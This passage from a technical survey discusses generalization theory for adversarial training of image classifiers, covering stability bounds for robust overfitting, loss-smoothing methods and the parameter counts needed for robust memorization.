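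Xiao and colleagues also apply their bound to cyclic learning rates. A rate that climbs from zero to $2\alpha$ and returns to zero has the same summed step size as a constant rate of $\alpha$, so for equal $T$ the bound on the generalization gap is the same. The cyclic rate helps because it usually needs fewer steps, which makes it another form of early stopping.

The other technique is weight averaging, which uses the mean of all the parameter vectors visited during training instead of the last one. A step taken at time $t$ affects only the vectors that come after it, so it counts with weight $(T - t + 1)/T$. For a constant step size these weights average one half, and the bound on the gap becomes

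$$\Big(\frac{L\eta}{2} + \frac{L^2}{n}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t,$$

half of its former value, while the bound on the optimization error stays the same. The halving applies equally to the $2L^2/n$ term, so it is not specific to adversarial training. It is also smaller for the usual decaying schedules, in which the large early steps have weights close to 1. For steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 over 100, 50 and 50 epochs, averaging the whole run leaves about 73% of the bound.

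### The experiments

Xiao and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN against an $\ell_\infty$ PGD attack. They followed the setup of Rice and colleagues and used its CIFAR-10 learning-rate schedule for all three data sets. For ImageNet, they took a ResNet-50 already trained by Mądry's group and trained it for 50 more epochs. Robust overfitting appeared on all four data sets. In the runs from scratch, robust test accuracy began to fall around epoch 100 while robust training accuracy kept rising.

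These runs confirm the phenomenon but do not test the formula, which is simplest for a constant step size. So Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on the three smaller data sets at a fixed learning rate of 0.01, with $\varepsilon$ set to 2/255, 4/255, 6/255, 8/255 and 10/255. Robust test accuracy fell faster when $\varepsilon$ was larger, which is consistent with the $\eta$ term. This is the best evidence for the theory, but it supports only the direction of the effect. Xiao and colleagues did not estimate $L_z$, so they could not predict a rate of decline to compare with the measured one, and they reported no error bars.

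The decline was close to linear in $T$ at $\varepsilon = 2/255$ and closer to $\sqrt{T}$ at large radii. Xiao and colleagues list this among their limitations, because the theory gives both rates but does not explain why the rate should depend on the radius. One possible reason is the cap from Bassily and colleagues' bound. The combined upper bound grows linearly until $T = 16L^2/\eta^2$ and like $\sqrt{T}$ afterwards, and doubling $\varepsilon$ makes the change come four times as early. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since the bounds limit parameter distance in convex problems and the measurements are accuracies of deep networks.

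Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, also measured the gap in ResNet-18 networks trained with radius $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 8/255. The gap increased with $\varepsilon$ and was already large at 2/255. Their bound averages over the data distribution instead of taking the worst-case data set, so it depends on gradient noise and on the loss and curvature at the starting point. It still contains the term $L\eta\alpha T$.

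### More data and other attacks

Neither the $\eta$ term nor the best stopping time improves much with more data. In the worked example, an infinite data set would leave $T^*$ at 10,000 steps and the bound at 2.01. In *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute robust overfitting to the $\eta$ term and the rest of the gap to a shortage of data. They say the bound suggests that robust test error grows with $T$ even with infinitely many training samples. *PRBench* (2025), a robustness benchmark, repeats the claim that the $\eta$ term contributes to robust overfitting.

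The infinite-data claim is probably an artefact of the proof. With infinitely many examples, SGD would almost never draw the replaced example, so the two runs would stay identical and the gap would be zero. The $\eta$ term remains only because the recursion adds $\alpha\eta$ at every shared step, even before the runs separate. Counting these additions only after the runs separate would multiply the term by about $T/n$ during the first pass.

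This correction does not help with the many passes used in practice. With the number of passes and the step size fixed, doubling the data set doubles the $\eta$ term, which fits the experiments even worse than the $\sqrt{T}$ term did.

In *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2025), Tian and Mao also object that the bound is the same for every way of choosing perturbations. The derivation of $\eta = 2L_z\varepsilon$ uses only the fact that both perturbed inputs lie within $\varepsilon$ of the original, not that they are the worst such inputs. A rule that shifted every image by the same fixed vector would give the same $\eta$, even though it creates no kinks.

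Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, added the attack's inaccuracy to $\varepsilon$ in the bound and inferred that training with a weak attack should generalize worse. Tian and Mao weakened PGD by replacing its sign function with a smooth approximation, $\tanh(\gamma u)$. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the perturbation respond less abruptly when the parameters change. On CIFAR-10, the generalization gap narrowed as $\gamma$ fell, even when they measured it with the ordinary sign-based attack. Test error rose after the learning-rate drop at epoch 100 with $\gamma = 10^5$, which is almost the sign function, but not with $\gamma = 10$.

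The last comparison measured each network against its own training attack. The networks trained with smoother attacks remained vulnerable to the sign-based attack even on their training images, so their gap may be narrower partly because they are less robust on the training data. Still, the experiment shows that the choice of perturbation matters at a fixed $\varepsilon$, and $\eta$ does not reflect this.

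Tian and Mao's alternative bound replaces $\eta$ with the "expansiveness" of the attack, which is how far the perturbation moves per unit change in the parameters, ignoring very small parameter changes. If expansiveness has a finite limit, the bound shrinks like $1/n$. But in the non-convex version, the terms at least double with every training step, so their sum exceeds 50,000 within 16 steps and cancels the benefit of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. The bound also does not approach zero as $n$ grows for robustness against the sign-based attack, which is the case that matters most. Tian and Mao acknowledge that an upper bound may not be enough to explain poor generalization, and this objection also applies to Xiao and colleagues' upper bound.

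### The timing of the fall

The strongest evidence that the gap does not follow the bound comes from the learning-rate schedule. Measured in learning rate times epochs, the first 100 epochs at 0.1 contribute 10 to the summed step size, the next 50 at 0.01 contribute 0.5, and the last 50 at 0.001 contribute 0.05. About 95% of the total of 10.55 accumulates before the observed fall begins. If the gap followed the bound, it would reach nearly its full size by epoch 100.

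Even with constants chosen to suit the data, the bound rises far less than robust test error does. If the constants put the minimum of the excess-risk bound exactly at epoch 100, the remaining epochs increase the summed step size by 5.5%, but the bound rises by only about 0.14% because the curve is flat near its minimum. In the best-known run of Rice and colleagues, robust test error rose by about a fifth. The non-convex theorem does not cover this schedule because it requires step sizes that shrink like $c/t$ from the start.

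The runs at a fixed learning rate of 0.01 partly address this, because robust test accuracy fell in them too. Robust overfitting therefore does not require a drop in the learning rate. Wang and colleagues add that on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the gap grew throughout training, including the first 100 epochs, when robust test accuracy was still improving. This fits a theory of the gap, but it does not explain why accuracy began to fall just as the learning rate was cut tenfold.

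The theory could still fit the timing if the kinks became much sharper late in training. The constant $L_z$ is a maximum over all possible parameters, and its local value could change during training. For the last 100 epochs to contribute as much to the bound as the first 100, the local value of $\eta$ would have to be about 18 times as large after the first learning-rate drop. Xiao and colleagues suggest treating $L_z$ as a function of $\theta$ and penalizing it during training, but they did not measure how $L_z$ changes.

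## Do more stable training algorithms overfit less?

If kinks in the adversarial loss cause robust overfitting, an algorithm that suppresses their effect should reduce the overfitting. Checking this prediction tests the stability account more directly than comparing an upper bound with a learning curve. Several such algorithms improve robustness on new data, but in the most informative experiment, almost all of the improvement remains without the smoothing that the theory relies on.

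### Smoothing the training loss

In 2024, Xiao and colleagues built a training algorithm around the Moreau envelope, a standard tool for rounding off kinks. Let $h_S(\theta)$ be the average adversarial loss over the training set $S$. The algorithm keeps a second parameter vector $u$, the anchor, and penalizes distance from it:

$$M_S(u) = \min_\theta\Big[h_S(\theta) + \frac{p}{2}\|\theta - u\|^2\Big].$$

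If $\theta_S(u)$ is the minimizer, the envelope's gradient at $u$ is $p(u - \theta_S(u))$.

In the one-dimensional logistic example with $x = y = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the slope of the adversarial loss jumps from $-0.55$ to $-0.45$ at $w = 0$. With $p = 1$, every anchor $u$ between $-0.55$ and $-0.45$ has its minimizer at this kink, so the envelope's slope at $u$ equals $u$ and rises steadily across the interval instead of jumping. Two anchors 0.0002 apart have slopes at most 0.0002 apart, so a gradient step on the same example can no longer push them far apart.

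The envelope has the same global minima as $h_S$, because the penalty is zero when $\theta = u$. Weight decay instead shifts the minimum towards zero.

Suppose first that the algorithm finds $\theta_S(u)$ exactly and then moves the anchor:

$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha p\,(\theta_S(u) - u).$$

If the loss is convex, the envelope is convex and $p$-smooth, so a step with $\alpha \le 1/p$ on the same envelope cannot increase the distance between two anchors. But two runs on data sets that differ in one example have slightly different envelopes. Replacing one example changes the gradient of the average loss by at most $2L/n$. The function in brackets has curvature of at least $p$ in every direction, so its minimizer moves by at most $2L/(pn)$. Each step therefore adds at most $2\alpha L/n$ to the distance between the anchors, the same bound as for a smooth loss, and the $\eta$ term disappears.

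An actual run only approximates $\theta_S(u)$. If its average error is $\xi$, the bound becomes

$$\text{expected gap} \le L\Big(\frac{2L}{n} + 2p\xi\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t,$$

where $T$ now counts anchor updates. The error of SGD on the inner problem shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ over $N$ steps, so the $1/n$ rate requires about $n^2$ steps, as many as in the impractical schedule of Bassily and colleagues. To avoid extra computation, Xiao and colleagues suggest moving the anchor once per epoch. One pass leaves an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, too large by a factor of about 220 if the constants are equal. The theorem does not guarantee the $1/n$ rate for training of this kind.

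### Extending the guarantee to non-convex losses

A network's loss is not convex, so the inner problem could have several minima. A large enough $p$ prevents this if the ordinary loss is $\beta$-smooth. The curvature of such a loss is never below $-\beta$, so adding $\beta\|\theta\|^2/2$ makes it convex for each fixed perturbation. The added term doesn't depend on the perturbation, and a maximum of convex functions is convex, so the adversarial loss plus this term is also convex. This property of the adversarial loss is called weak convexity. Taking the maximum can create V-shaped kinks, but not inverted ones.

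With $p > \beta$, the inner problem has curvature of at least $p - \beta$ and a single minimum. Replacing one example moves this minimum by at most $2L/(n(p-\beta))$. The envelope is smooth but no longer convex, so shared steps can stretch the distance between runs, as in the non-convex analysis of Hardt and colleagues. If the steps shrink like $1/t$ and the inner solutions are accurate enough, the bound on the gap is of order

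$$\frac{L^2\,T^q}{\min\{\beta,\, p-\beta\}\;n}, \qquad q < 1.$$

The extra term proportional to $\varepsilon T^q$ in the bound for SGD is gone.

### Robust accuracy with and without the smoothing

Xiao and colleagues first tested a problem with kinks in the loss but no adversary. They estimated the centre of a ten-dimensional Gaussian from 10 to 100,000 samples, using the loss $\|\theta - z\|_1$. SGD's generalization gap did not approach zero as the sample grew, while the envelope method's quickly did. So kinks can affect generalization in a problem that satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

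They then trained networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against an $\ell_\infty$ PGD attack with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Robust test accuracy fell from around epoch 100 with SGD, as usual, but not with the envelope method. Networks trained with the envelope method still fitted the perturbed training images well, so slower fitting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The next table gives robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a 28-layer Wide ResNet under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The SGD baseline without extra data comes from earlier work. The extra data are images labeled by a model rather than by people.

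| Training loss | Extra data | SGD (%) | Envelope (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | no | 50.80 | 51.66 | 0.86 |
| Adversarial | yes | 58.41 | 59.14 | 0.73 |
| TRADES | no | 51.91 | 55.23 | 3.32 |
| TRADES | yes | 59.45 | 62.76 | 3.31 |

The gain from the envelope is almost the same with and without extra data. Xiao and colleagues take this as support for their bound, which adds the $\varepsilon$ term to the $1/n$ term. But any two improvements that work independently would give this pattern. The theory also does not explain why TRADES benefits about four times as much as plain adversarial training.

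A further experiment with TRADES weakens the smoothing explanation. Xiao and colleagues varied $p$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^5$, and robust accuracy stayed between 62.40% and 63.86% with no trend. Setting $p = 0$ removes the quadratic penalty and reduces the method to weight averaging, in which $u$ is a running average of the parameters. Robust accuracy was then 63.17%, even though Xiao and colleagues say weight averaging has no guarantee of uniform stability when the loss has kinks.

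They also varied how much of the old anchor each update keeps. Keeping 99.5% gave 63.17% robust accuracy, and keeping none gave 56.86%, similar to SGD. Keeping none is the proximal point method, which they prove stable for convex losses but not for weakly convex ones. In this experiment, robust accuracy depended strongly on averaging and hardly at all on the penalty that smooths the loss.

### Adding noise to the parameters

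Xing and colleagues proposed adding noise to keep training away from the kinks, since a random point is unlikely to land very close to one. At each step, their algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the weights and the input, computes the attack and the gradient at this noisy point, and applies the update to the original weights.

Let $\rho$ be the probability that it does. With an exact attack, small enough steps and constants left out, the distance between two runs is of order

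$$\Big(\sqrt{\rho} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\Big)\alpha\sqrt{T} + \Big(\frac{1}{n} + \rho\Big)\alpha T.$$

Without noise, the first term is $\alpha\sqrt{T}$. With suitable noise, $\rho$ tends to zero as $n$ grows, and so does the factor multiplying $\alpha\sqrt{T}$. The theorem covers linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss, with Gaussian inputs. Xing and colleagues also give a bound for two-layer networks in which only the hidden layer is trained and its weights barely change.

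Their simulation used linear regression with ten inputs, 1,000 examples and $\varepsilon = 2$. They measured how much the gradient changed per unit change in the weights. Noise lowered the 99.9th percentile of this ratio from 323 to between 234 and 248, but lowered the mean only from 179 to between 168 and 175. This fits the idea that noise mostly removes rare, sharp jumps. They also report that noise narrowed the gap between training and test performance on CIFAR-10. However, noise is also a common regularizer and can narrow the gap by making the training data harder to fit.

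Kanai and colleagues used EntropySGD, which replaces the training loss with an average over nearby parameters:

$$-\log\int \exp\Big(-h_S(\theta') - \frac{p}{2}\|\theta - \theta'\|^2\Big)\,d\theta'.$$

This is a soft version of the Moreau envelope. Its gradient is $p(\theta - \bar\theta)$, where $\bar\theta$ is the mean of the nearby parameters, weighted towards those with low loss. Kanai and colleagues proved that this gradient has no jumps for any non-negative loss, even one with kinks. The new objective is smooth with constant $p + p^2 V$, where $V$ is the largest norm of the covariance matrix of the nearby parameters.

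They trained 18-layer networks three times in each setting, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in $\ell_\infty$. EntropySGD raised robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.0% to 49.2% under AutoAttack. Under PGD, it raised robust test accuracy from 53.1% to 59.1% on SVHN and from 27.7% to 28.7% on CIFAR-100. These figures come from each network's best epoch, chosen by robust test accuracy, so they show that EntropySGD reached a higher peak but don't measure how far accuracy fell afterwards. EntropySGD also lowered robust training accuracy, so regularization could explain the gains.

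The gains also overlap with those of adversarial weight perturbation, which seeks weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. EntropySGD improved SVHN accuracy by 6.0 points without weight perturbation but by only 0.6 points with it, and adding EntropySGD to weight perturbation did not improve CIFAR-100 accuracy. Both methods may work mainly by finding flatter regions of the loss.

In the same paper's smoothness analysis, the local smoothness constant is $\beta + L_z^2/c$ when the worst perturbation lies inside the allowed region, at a peak with curvature of at least $c$. Defences that flatten the loss around each input make $c$ smaller, which raises the constant. A network that responds less to changes in its input could therefore be less stable to train.

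### Changing the attack

Free adversarial training saves computation by using each gradient calculation to update both the perturbation and the parameters. *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (Cheng, Fu and Farnia, 2024) reports experiments in which it could have a smaller generalization gap than standard adversarial training over a similar number of training iterations. Matching the iterations partly controls for the length of training, but not for the strength of the attack, because free training uses perturbations that are less fully optimized for the current parameters.

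Tian and Mao varied the attack more systematically, both by smoothing the sign function in PGD and by trying a family of attacks indexed by a number $k$. With $k = 1$, each step changes only the input coordinate with the largest gradient. With $k = 2$, each step follows the gradient at a fixed length, and with $k = \infty$, it uses the usual sign function. For gradients whose $d$ coordinates all have size at least $r$, the maximum rate at which the step's direction changes per unit change in the gradient is at least $1/(r d^{1/k})$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, this lower bound is about 3,000 times as high for the sign function as for $k = 1$.

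The generalization gap on CIFAR-10 tended to grow with $k$ and exceeded 30 points for nearly every value from 1.3 upwards. Test error rose late in training for $k = 2$ and $k = 6$ but not for $k = 1$. The stability account predicts this trend. But the sign-based attack was also the strongest of the family on the training images, so a more abrupt attack was also harder to resist.

### Replacing worst-case constants

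The data-dependent analysis of Wang and colleagues uses on-average stability, which takes the expected change in loss when the data set, the replacement example and the test example all come from the true distribution. For a convex loss, a constant step size and at most one pass over the data, their bound is

$$L\eta\alpha T + \frac{2L\alpha T}{n}\Big((1+\sqrt{2})\sigma + 2\sqrt{L\eta}\Big) + \frac{4L\sqrt{\alpha r T}}{n}.$$

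Here $\sigma$ measures how much gradients vary between examples, and $r$ is the amount by which the expected adversarial loss at the starting point exceeds its minimum. The result suggests that a good starting point helps generalization, which a bound using only worst-case constants cannot show.

The improvement is small when the $\eta$ term makes up much of the bound. With $L = 1$, $\alpha = 0.01$, $\eta = 0.01$, $\sigma = 0.1$, $r = 2$ and one pass over 50,000 examples, the part of the bound that shrinks with $n$ falls from 0.020 in the worst-case version to 0.011, but the $\eta$ term is 5 in both.

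For non-convex losses, Wang and colleagues replace $\beta$ in the exponent of $T$ with a quantity that depends on the average curvature at the starting point, but again only for a single pass. Robust overfitting involves many passes, and their bound for that case uses $\beta$ again. That bound still depends on the data through the final model's expected adversarial loss on new data, but this loss is close to what a theory should predict.

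Another experiment tested the effect of the data distribution by adding small, disruptive changes to the training and test images of CIFAR-100. Larger changes narrowed the robust generalization gap but lowered robust test accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues improved their early-stopping bound for two-layer networks by smoothing with the Moreau envelope. Their analysis allows any starting point and isn't limited to wide networks that behave almost like linear models, so it brings the smoothing argument somewhat closer to real networks.

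Recent work has extended stability bounds to training on several machines. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) analyses machines that train separately and share parameters with their neighbours. For convex losses, its bound grows with $\varepsilon$ and the number of steps, and experiments on logistic regression are consistent with this. Two other papers study federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. *How Does the Smoothness Approximation Method Facilitate Generalization for Federated Adversarial Learning?* (2025) applies smooth approximations of the adversarial loss to two such algorithms. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Federated Adversarial Learning* (2026) derives bounds in which stronger attacks can worsen generalization.

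### Comparing training schemes by their smoothness

*PRBench* uses approximate smoothness to explain why some training schemes have smaller gaps than others. Let $G$ be the fastest rate at which the network's scores can change with the parameters, and $J$ the fastest rate at which they can change with the input. Let $H$ be the fastest rate at which the scores' parameter gradients can change with the input. For plain adversarial training, the benchmark's theorem gives $\eta = 4H\varepsilon + 2G$. Some schemes add a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, on the squared difference between the predicted probabilities for clean and perturbed inputs. For these it gives

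$$\eta = 4H\varepsilon + 2\nu G + 2\lambda\varepsilon(\nu^2 H + 2\nu J G),$$

where $\nu$ is the largest change in the probabilities that a perturbation can cause. According to the paper, a well-chosen penalty makes $\nu$ small and can thereby bring $\eta$ below its value for plain adversarial training.

This argument is flawed. The two formulas should agree when $\lambda = 0$, because the penalty disappears, but the second contains $2\nu G$ where the first has $2G$. For any given $\nu$, the penalty can only increase $\eta$. Training also cannot change $\nu$, because $\nu$ is defined as a maximum over all possible parameters.

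The benchmark's measurements are more useful. The next table shows robust accuracy for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. Training accuracy is calculated by adding the gap to test accuracy. Adversarial logit pairing uses the penalty above. KL-PGD has no penalty and trains with the ordinary loss on perturbations chosen to change the predicted probabilities as much as possible.

| Training scheme | Training (%) | Test (%) | Gap (points) |
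|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 74.48 | 49.46 | 25.02 |
| TRADES | 69.27 | 53.15 | 16.12 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 62.52 | 54.08 | 8.44 |
| KL-PGD | 63.00 | 48.43 | 14.57 |
| Uniform random noise | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

KL-PGD uses no penalty but has a smaller gap than TRADES, so a penalty is not necessary for a narrow gap. Its test accuracy is slightly lower than that of plain adversarial training, so its gap is smaller only because it fits the training data less well. Adversarial logit pairing narrows the gap by 16.6 points, of which only 4.6 come from higher test accuracy. Training on random noise almost eliminates the gap because the network has almost no robustness on either the training set or the test set.

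## How large must a network be to fit its training set robustly?

The stability bounds do not contain the number of parameters $P$. Another group of results describes what a network of a given size can represent, regardless of how it is trained. Fitting a training set robustly can take barely more parameters than fitting it normally, or hundreds of times as many, depending mostly on the perturbation radius.

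### One ball around each example

Robust memorization means giving the correct label at every point within $\varepsilon$ of every training input. Let $\lambda$ be the class distance, the smallest distance between two training inputs with different labels. If $\varepsilon < \lambda/2$, the balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around inputs with different labels do not overlap, and copying the label of the nearest training input classifies every point in them correctly. If $\varepsilon > \lambda/2$, two balls with different labels share a point, so no classifier can label both balls correctly. Robust memorization therefore requires the ratio $\rho = 2\varepsilon/\lambda$ to be below 1. Classes in real data sets tend to lie much farther apart than the usual $\varepsilon$, as Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, so robust memorization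 should normally be possible.

Ordinary memorization, with $\varepsilon = 0$, is the baseline, and it needs surprisingly few parameters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that $\sqrt{n}$ parameters are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and that no smaller number works for every data set. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 224, and the network needs at least 3,072 more weights to take the colour values as input. Such networks are artificial because each weight must store a great many digits.

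### Building a robust network from bumps

Li and colleagues proved that about $nd$ parameters suffice for robust memorization with two classes, up to logarithmic factors, if $\varepsilon < \lambda/4$. Their network adds up one bump $\psi_i$ for each training input $x_i$ with a positive label. To build a bump, a small subnetwork computes the squared distance from $x$ to $x_i$, which takes roughly $d$ parameters because the distance is a sum over $d$ coordinates. Further layers turn this distance into a number above $3/4$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x_i$ and below $1/(2n)$ beyond a larger radius $R$. No ball around a negative example comes within $R$ of $x_i$. The network's output is

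$$F(x) = 4\sum_{i:\,y_i = 1}\psi_i(x) - \frac52.$$

Near a positive example, one bump alone makes the output at least $4\cdot\frac34 - \frac52 = \frac12$. Near a negative example, there are at most $n$ bumps and each contributes less than $1/(2n)$, so the output is below $4\cdot\frac12 - \frac52 = -\frac12$. The output therefore has the correct sign on every ball.

Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, removed the logarithms and the restriction to $\lambda/4$. Their construction uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, in which each ball is a box, and labels $1, 2, 3, \dots$ For each training input they add up how far $x$ lies outside the box in each coordinate:

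$$E_i(x) = y_i - \frac{y_i}{\lambda - 2\varepsilon}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\{0,\ |x^{(j)} - x_i^{(j)}| - \varepsilon\}.$$

Inside the box, the sum is zero and $E_i = y_i$. Any point in a box with a different label lies at least $\lambda - 2\varepsilon$ outside the first box in some coordinate, so $E_i \le 0$ there. The largest $E_i$ therefore equals the correct label on every box.

This network has $(n-1)(12d+5)+2$ non-zero parameters. For CIFAR-10 that is about 1.8 billion parameters in 100,001 layers. The weights also grow without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\lambda/2$. No one would train such a network, and even when a robust solution exists, training may not find it. Yu and colleagues proved that even deciding whether a two-layer network of width two can robustly memorize a given data set is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case.

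### Why about √(nd) parameters are necessary

Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order $\sqrt{nd}$ on the number of parameters. Their proof uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks with $P$ parameters, the VC dimension is at most of order $P^2$. The proof shows that a family able to memorize any $n$ examples robustly has a VC dimension of at least about $nd/2$.

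Let $e_1, \dots, e_d$ be the points with a 1 in one coordinate and zeros elsewhere, each with an arbitrary label, $+1$ or $-1$. Let $v$ be the vector whose $j$-th coordinate is the label of $e_j$. The training set has two examples, $v$ with label $+1$ and $-v$ with label $-1$, which are $2\sqrt{d}$ apart. Each $e_j$ with a positive label differs from $v$ by 1 in every coordinate except the $j$-th, where they agree, so it is $\sqrt{d-1}$ away from $v$. Each $e_j$ with a negative label is equally far from $-v$. If $\varepsilon$ is at least $\sqrt{d-1}$, a network that fits the two examples robustly must also label all $d$ points correctly. With $n/2$ such pairs placed far apart, $n$ examples fix the labels of $nd/2$ points, so $P^2$ must be at least of order $nd$.

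For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{nd}$ is about 12,400 and $nd$ is about 154 million, so the gap between the two bounds is wide. The argument for the lower bound also works only for a very large radius, $\rho \ge \sqrt{1 - 1/d}$, which is 0.9998 for $d = 3{,}072$.

### How the cost depends on the radius

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, found bounds on the number of parameters needed for every $\rho$ between 0 and 1 in the $\ell_2$ norm. They count weights set to zero, whereas Li and colleagues and Yu and colleagues count only non-zero ones. If zeros are counted, the construction of Yu and colleagues needs about $nd^2$ parameters instead of $nd$.

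The new lower bound comes from the first layer. Suppose that the origin has one label and $e_1, \dots, e_d$ have the other, so $\lambda = 1$ and $\rho = 2\varepsilon$. A first layer with $m < d$ neurons ignores at least $d - m$ independent directions. If a point near the origin and a point near some $e_j$ differ only along ignored directions, the network must give them the same label. To prevent this, every $e_j$ must be at least $2\varepsilon$ away from the space of ignored directions. But some $e_j$ always lies within $\sqrt{m/d}$ of that space, so $\rho \le \sqrt{m/d}$, or

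$$m \ge \rho^2 d.$$

Each neuron has $d$ incoming weights, so the first layer alone needs about $\rho^2d^2$ parameters.

For the upper bound, Kim and colleagues project the data onto $m$ dimensions. A suitable projection multiplies the distances between examples by about $\sqrt{m/d}$, but the balls keep their radius. The balls stay separate if $m$ is a sufficiently large multiple of $\rho^2d$, which matches the necessary width up to logarithmic factors when $n > d$. Each layer of this width has about $\rho^4d^2$ weights, and the construction uses about $n$ layers, so the network has about $nd^2\rho^4$ weights in total.

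When $\rho$ is below about $1/\sqrt{d}$, a projection onto roughly $\log n$ dimensions is enough. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) also showed, by a different proof, that logarithmic width is enough in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*. After projecting the data, Kim and colleagues lay a grid over it, number the cells, and memorize a label for each occupied cell with the method of Vardi and colleagues. If $\rho \le 1/(5n\sqrt{d})$, each ball fits inside a single cell, and robust memorization needs no more parameters than ordinary memorization, up to logarithmic factors.

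The table applies these bounds to data of CIFAR-10's size, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| $\rho$ | Parameters necessary | Parameters sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-8}$ | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| 0.001 | 3,300 | 15,000 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 47 million |
| 0.5 | 2.4 million | 29 billion |

At $\rho = 0.001$, the construction may fail on an arbitrarily small part of each ball. The gap is large at the radii that matter in practice. The published version of *The Cost of Robustness* has matching bounds for every $\rho$ when $d$ is comparable to $n$ or larger, but CIFAR-10 falls outside this regime because it has sixteen times as many examples as dimensions.

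All these bounds cover the worst possible data set, and photographs are probably easier to fit. The Wide ResNet in the best-known run of Rice and colleagues has about 36 million parameters, and networks of roughly this size can fit the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly under attack. Robustness in these experiments is therefore not limited by a lack of parameters for fitting the training set.

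### The law of robustness

Fitting the balls around the training inputs leaves a network free to change abruptly everywhere else. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many parameters a network needs if it must fit the data and also be smooth everywhere. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant in the input, which is the smallest $\Lambda$ such that

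$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \Lambda\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can then change the output by at most $\Lambda\varepsilon$.

Their theorem concerns noisy labels, $y_i = g(x_i) + z_i$, where the noise $z_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Even the true function $g$ has an average squared error of about $\sigma^2$ on the training data. If a function with $P$ parameters brings this error down to $\sigma^2 - \tau$, it must have partly fitted the noise. The law of robustness says that, with high probability,

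$$\Lambda \gtrsim \tau\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}},$$

up to constants and logarithms.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian inputs and of inputs spread evenly over a sphere. With inputs scaled to a length of about 1, it limits how often a function with constant $\Lambda$ can stray from its mean:

$$\Pr\big(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-c\,d\,t^2/\Lambda^2}.$$

In high dimensions a smooth function is therefore almost constant, varying by only about $\Lambda/\sqrt{d}$ over most inputs. A function that fits the noise must bring the average of $f(x_i)z_i$ over the training set to about $\tau/2$. Any one fixed function does this with probability at most about $e^{-c\tau^2nd/\Lambda^2}$. A network with $P$ parameters of moderate size can represent roughly $e^P$ noticeably different functions, again up to logarithms. For any of them to fit the noise, $P$ must be at least of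 order $\tau^2nd/\Lambda^2$, and solving for $\Lambda$ gives the law.

If $\tau$ and the constants are of order one, a network therefore needs about $nd$, or roughly 150 million, parameters to fit CIFAR-10 with a Lipschitz constant of order one. With 36 million parameters the bound on $\Lambda$ is about 2, and with 1.5 million it is about 10. These figures are rough, since CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels and neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. If the images behaved like data with only 100 dimensions, the estimate would fall to 5 million parameters.

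According to *Does Order Matter*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) dropped the isoperimetry assumption and obtained a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ for any distribution on a bounded region, and Das, Batra and Srivastava (2025) extended the law from squared loss to a family that includes common classification losses. The first result is almost uninformative in high dimensions, because $n^{1/d}$ is only 1.004 for CIFAR-10.

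### Why neither result bounds robust error on new data

The bump network of Li and colleagues can fit its training set robustly and still fail on new inputs. Its output is negative everywhere except near positive training examples. If new positive examples usually lie farther than $R$ from all the old ones, the network misclassifies most of them even without an attack. With two equally common classes, its error on new data is then close to 50%, although its robust training error is zero. Other networks fit the same balls and classify clean new data well, so the number of parameters needed for robust memorization does not determine how well a network classifies new data.

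The law of robustness is also limited because it measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, which is a maximum over the whole input space. One steep region far from all the data can make this constant large without causing any robust error. A small constant doesn't guarantee low robust error either, because a smooth function can still be wrong on new inputs. Li and colleagues therefore object that this line of work considers only training error and worst-case smoothness. They show that low robust error on new data can require a network exponentially large in $d$, even when $nd$ parameters are enough to fit the training set robustly.

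In *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025) prove that if memorizing a training set robustly is much harder than memorizing it in the ordinary way, then robust accuracy on new data has an upper limit, which may be low. But their result is about networks that minimize the ordinary training loss, so we can conclude little from it about adversarial training.

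### An attempt to extend the law to new data

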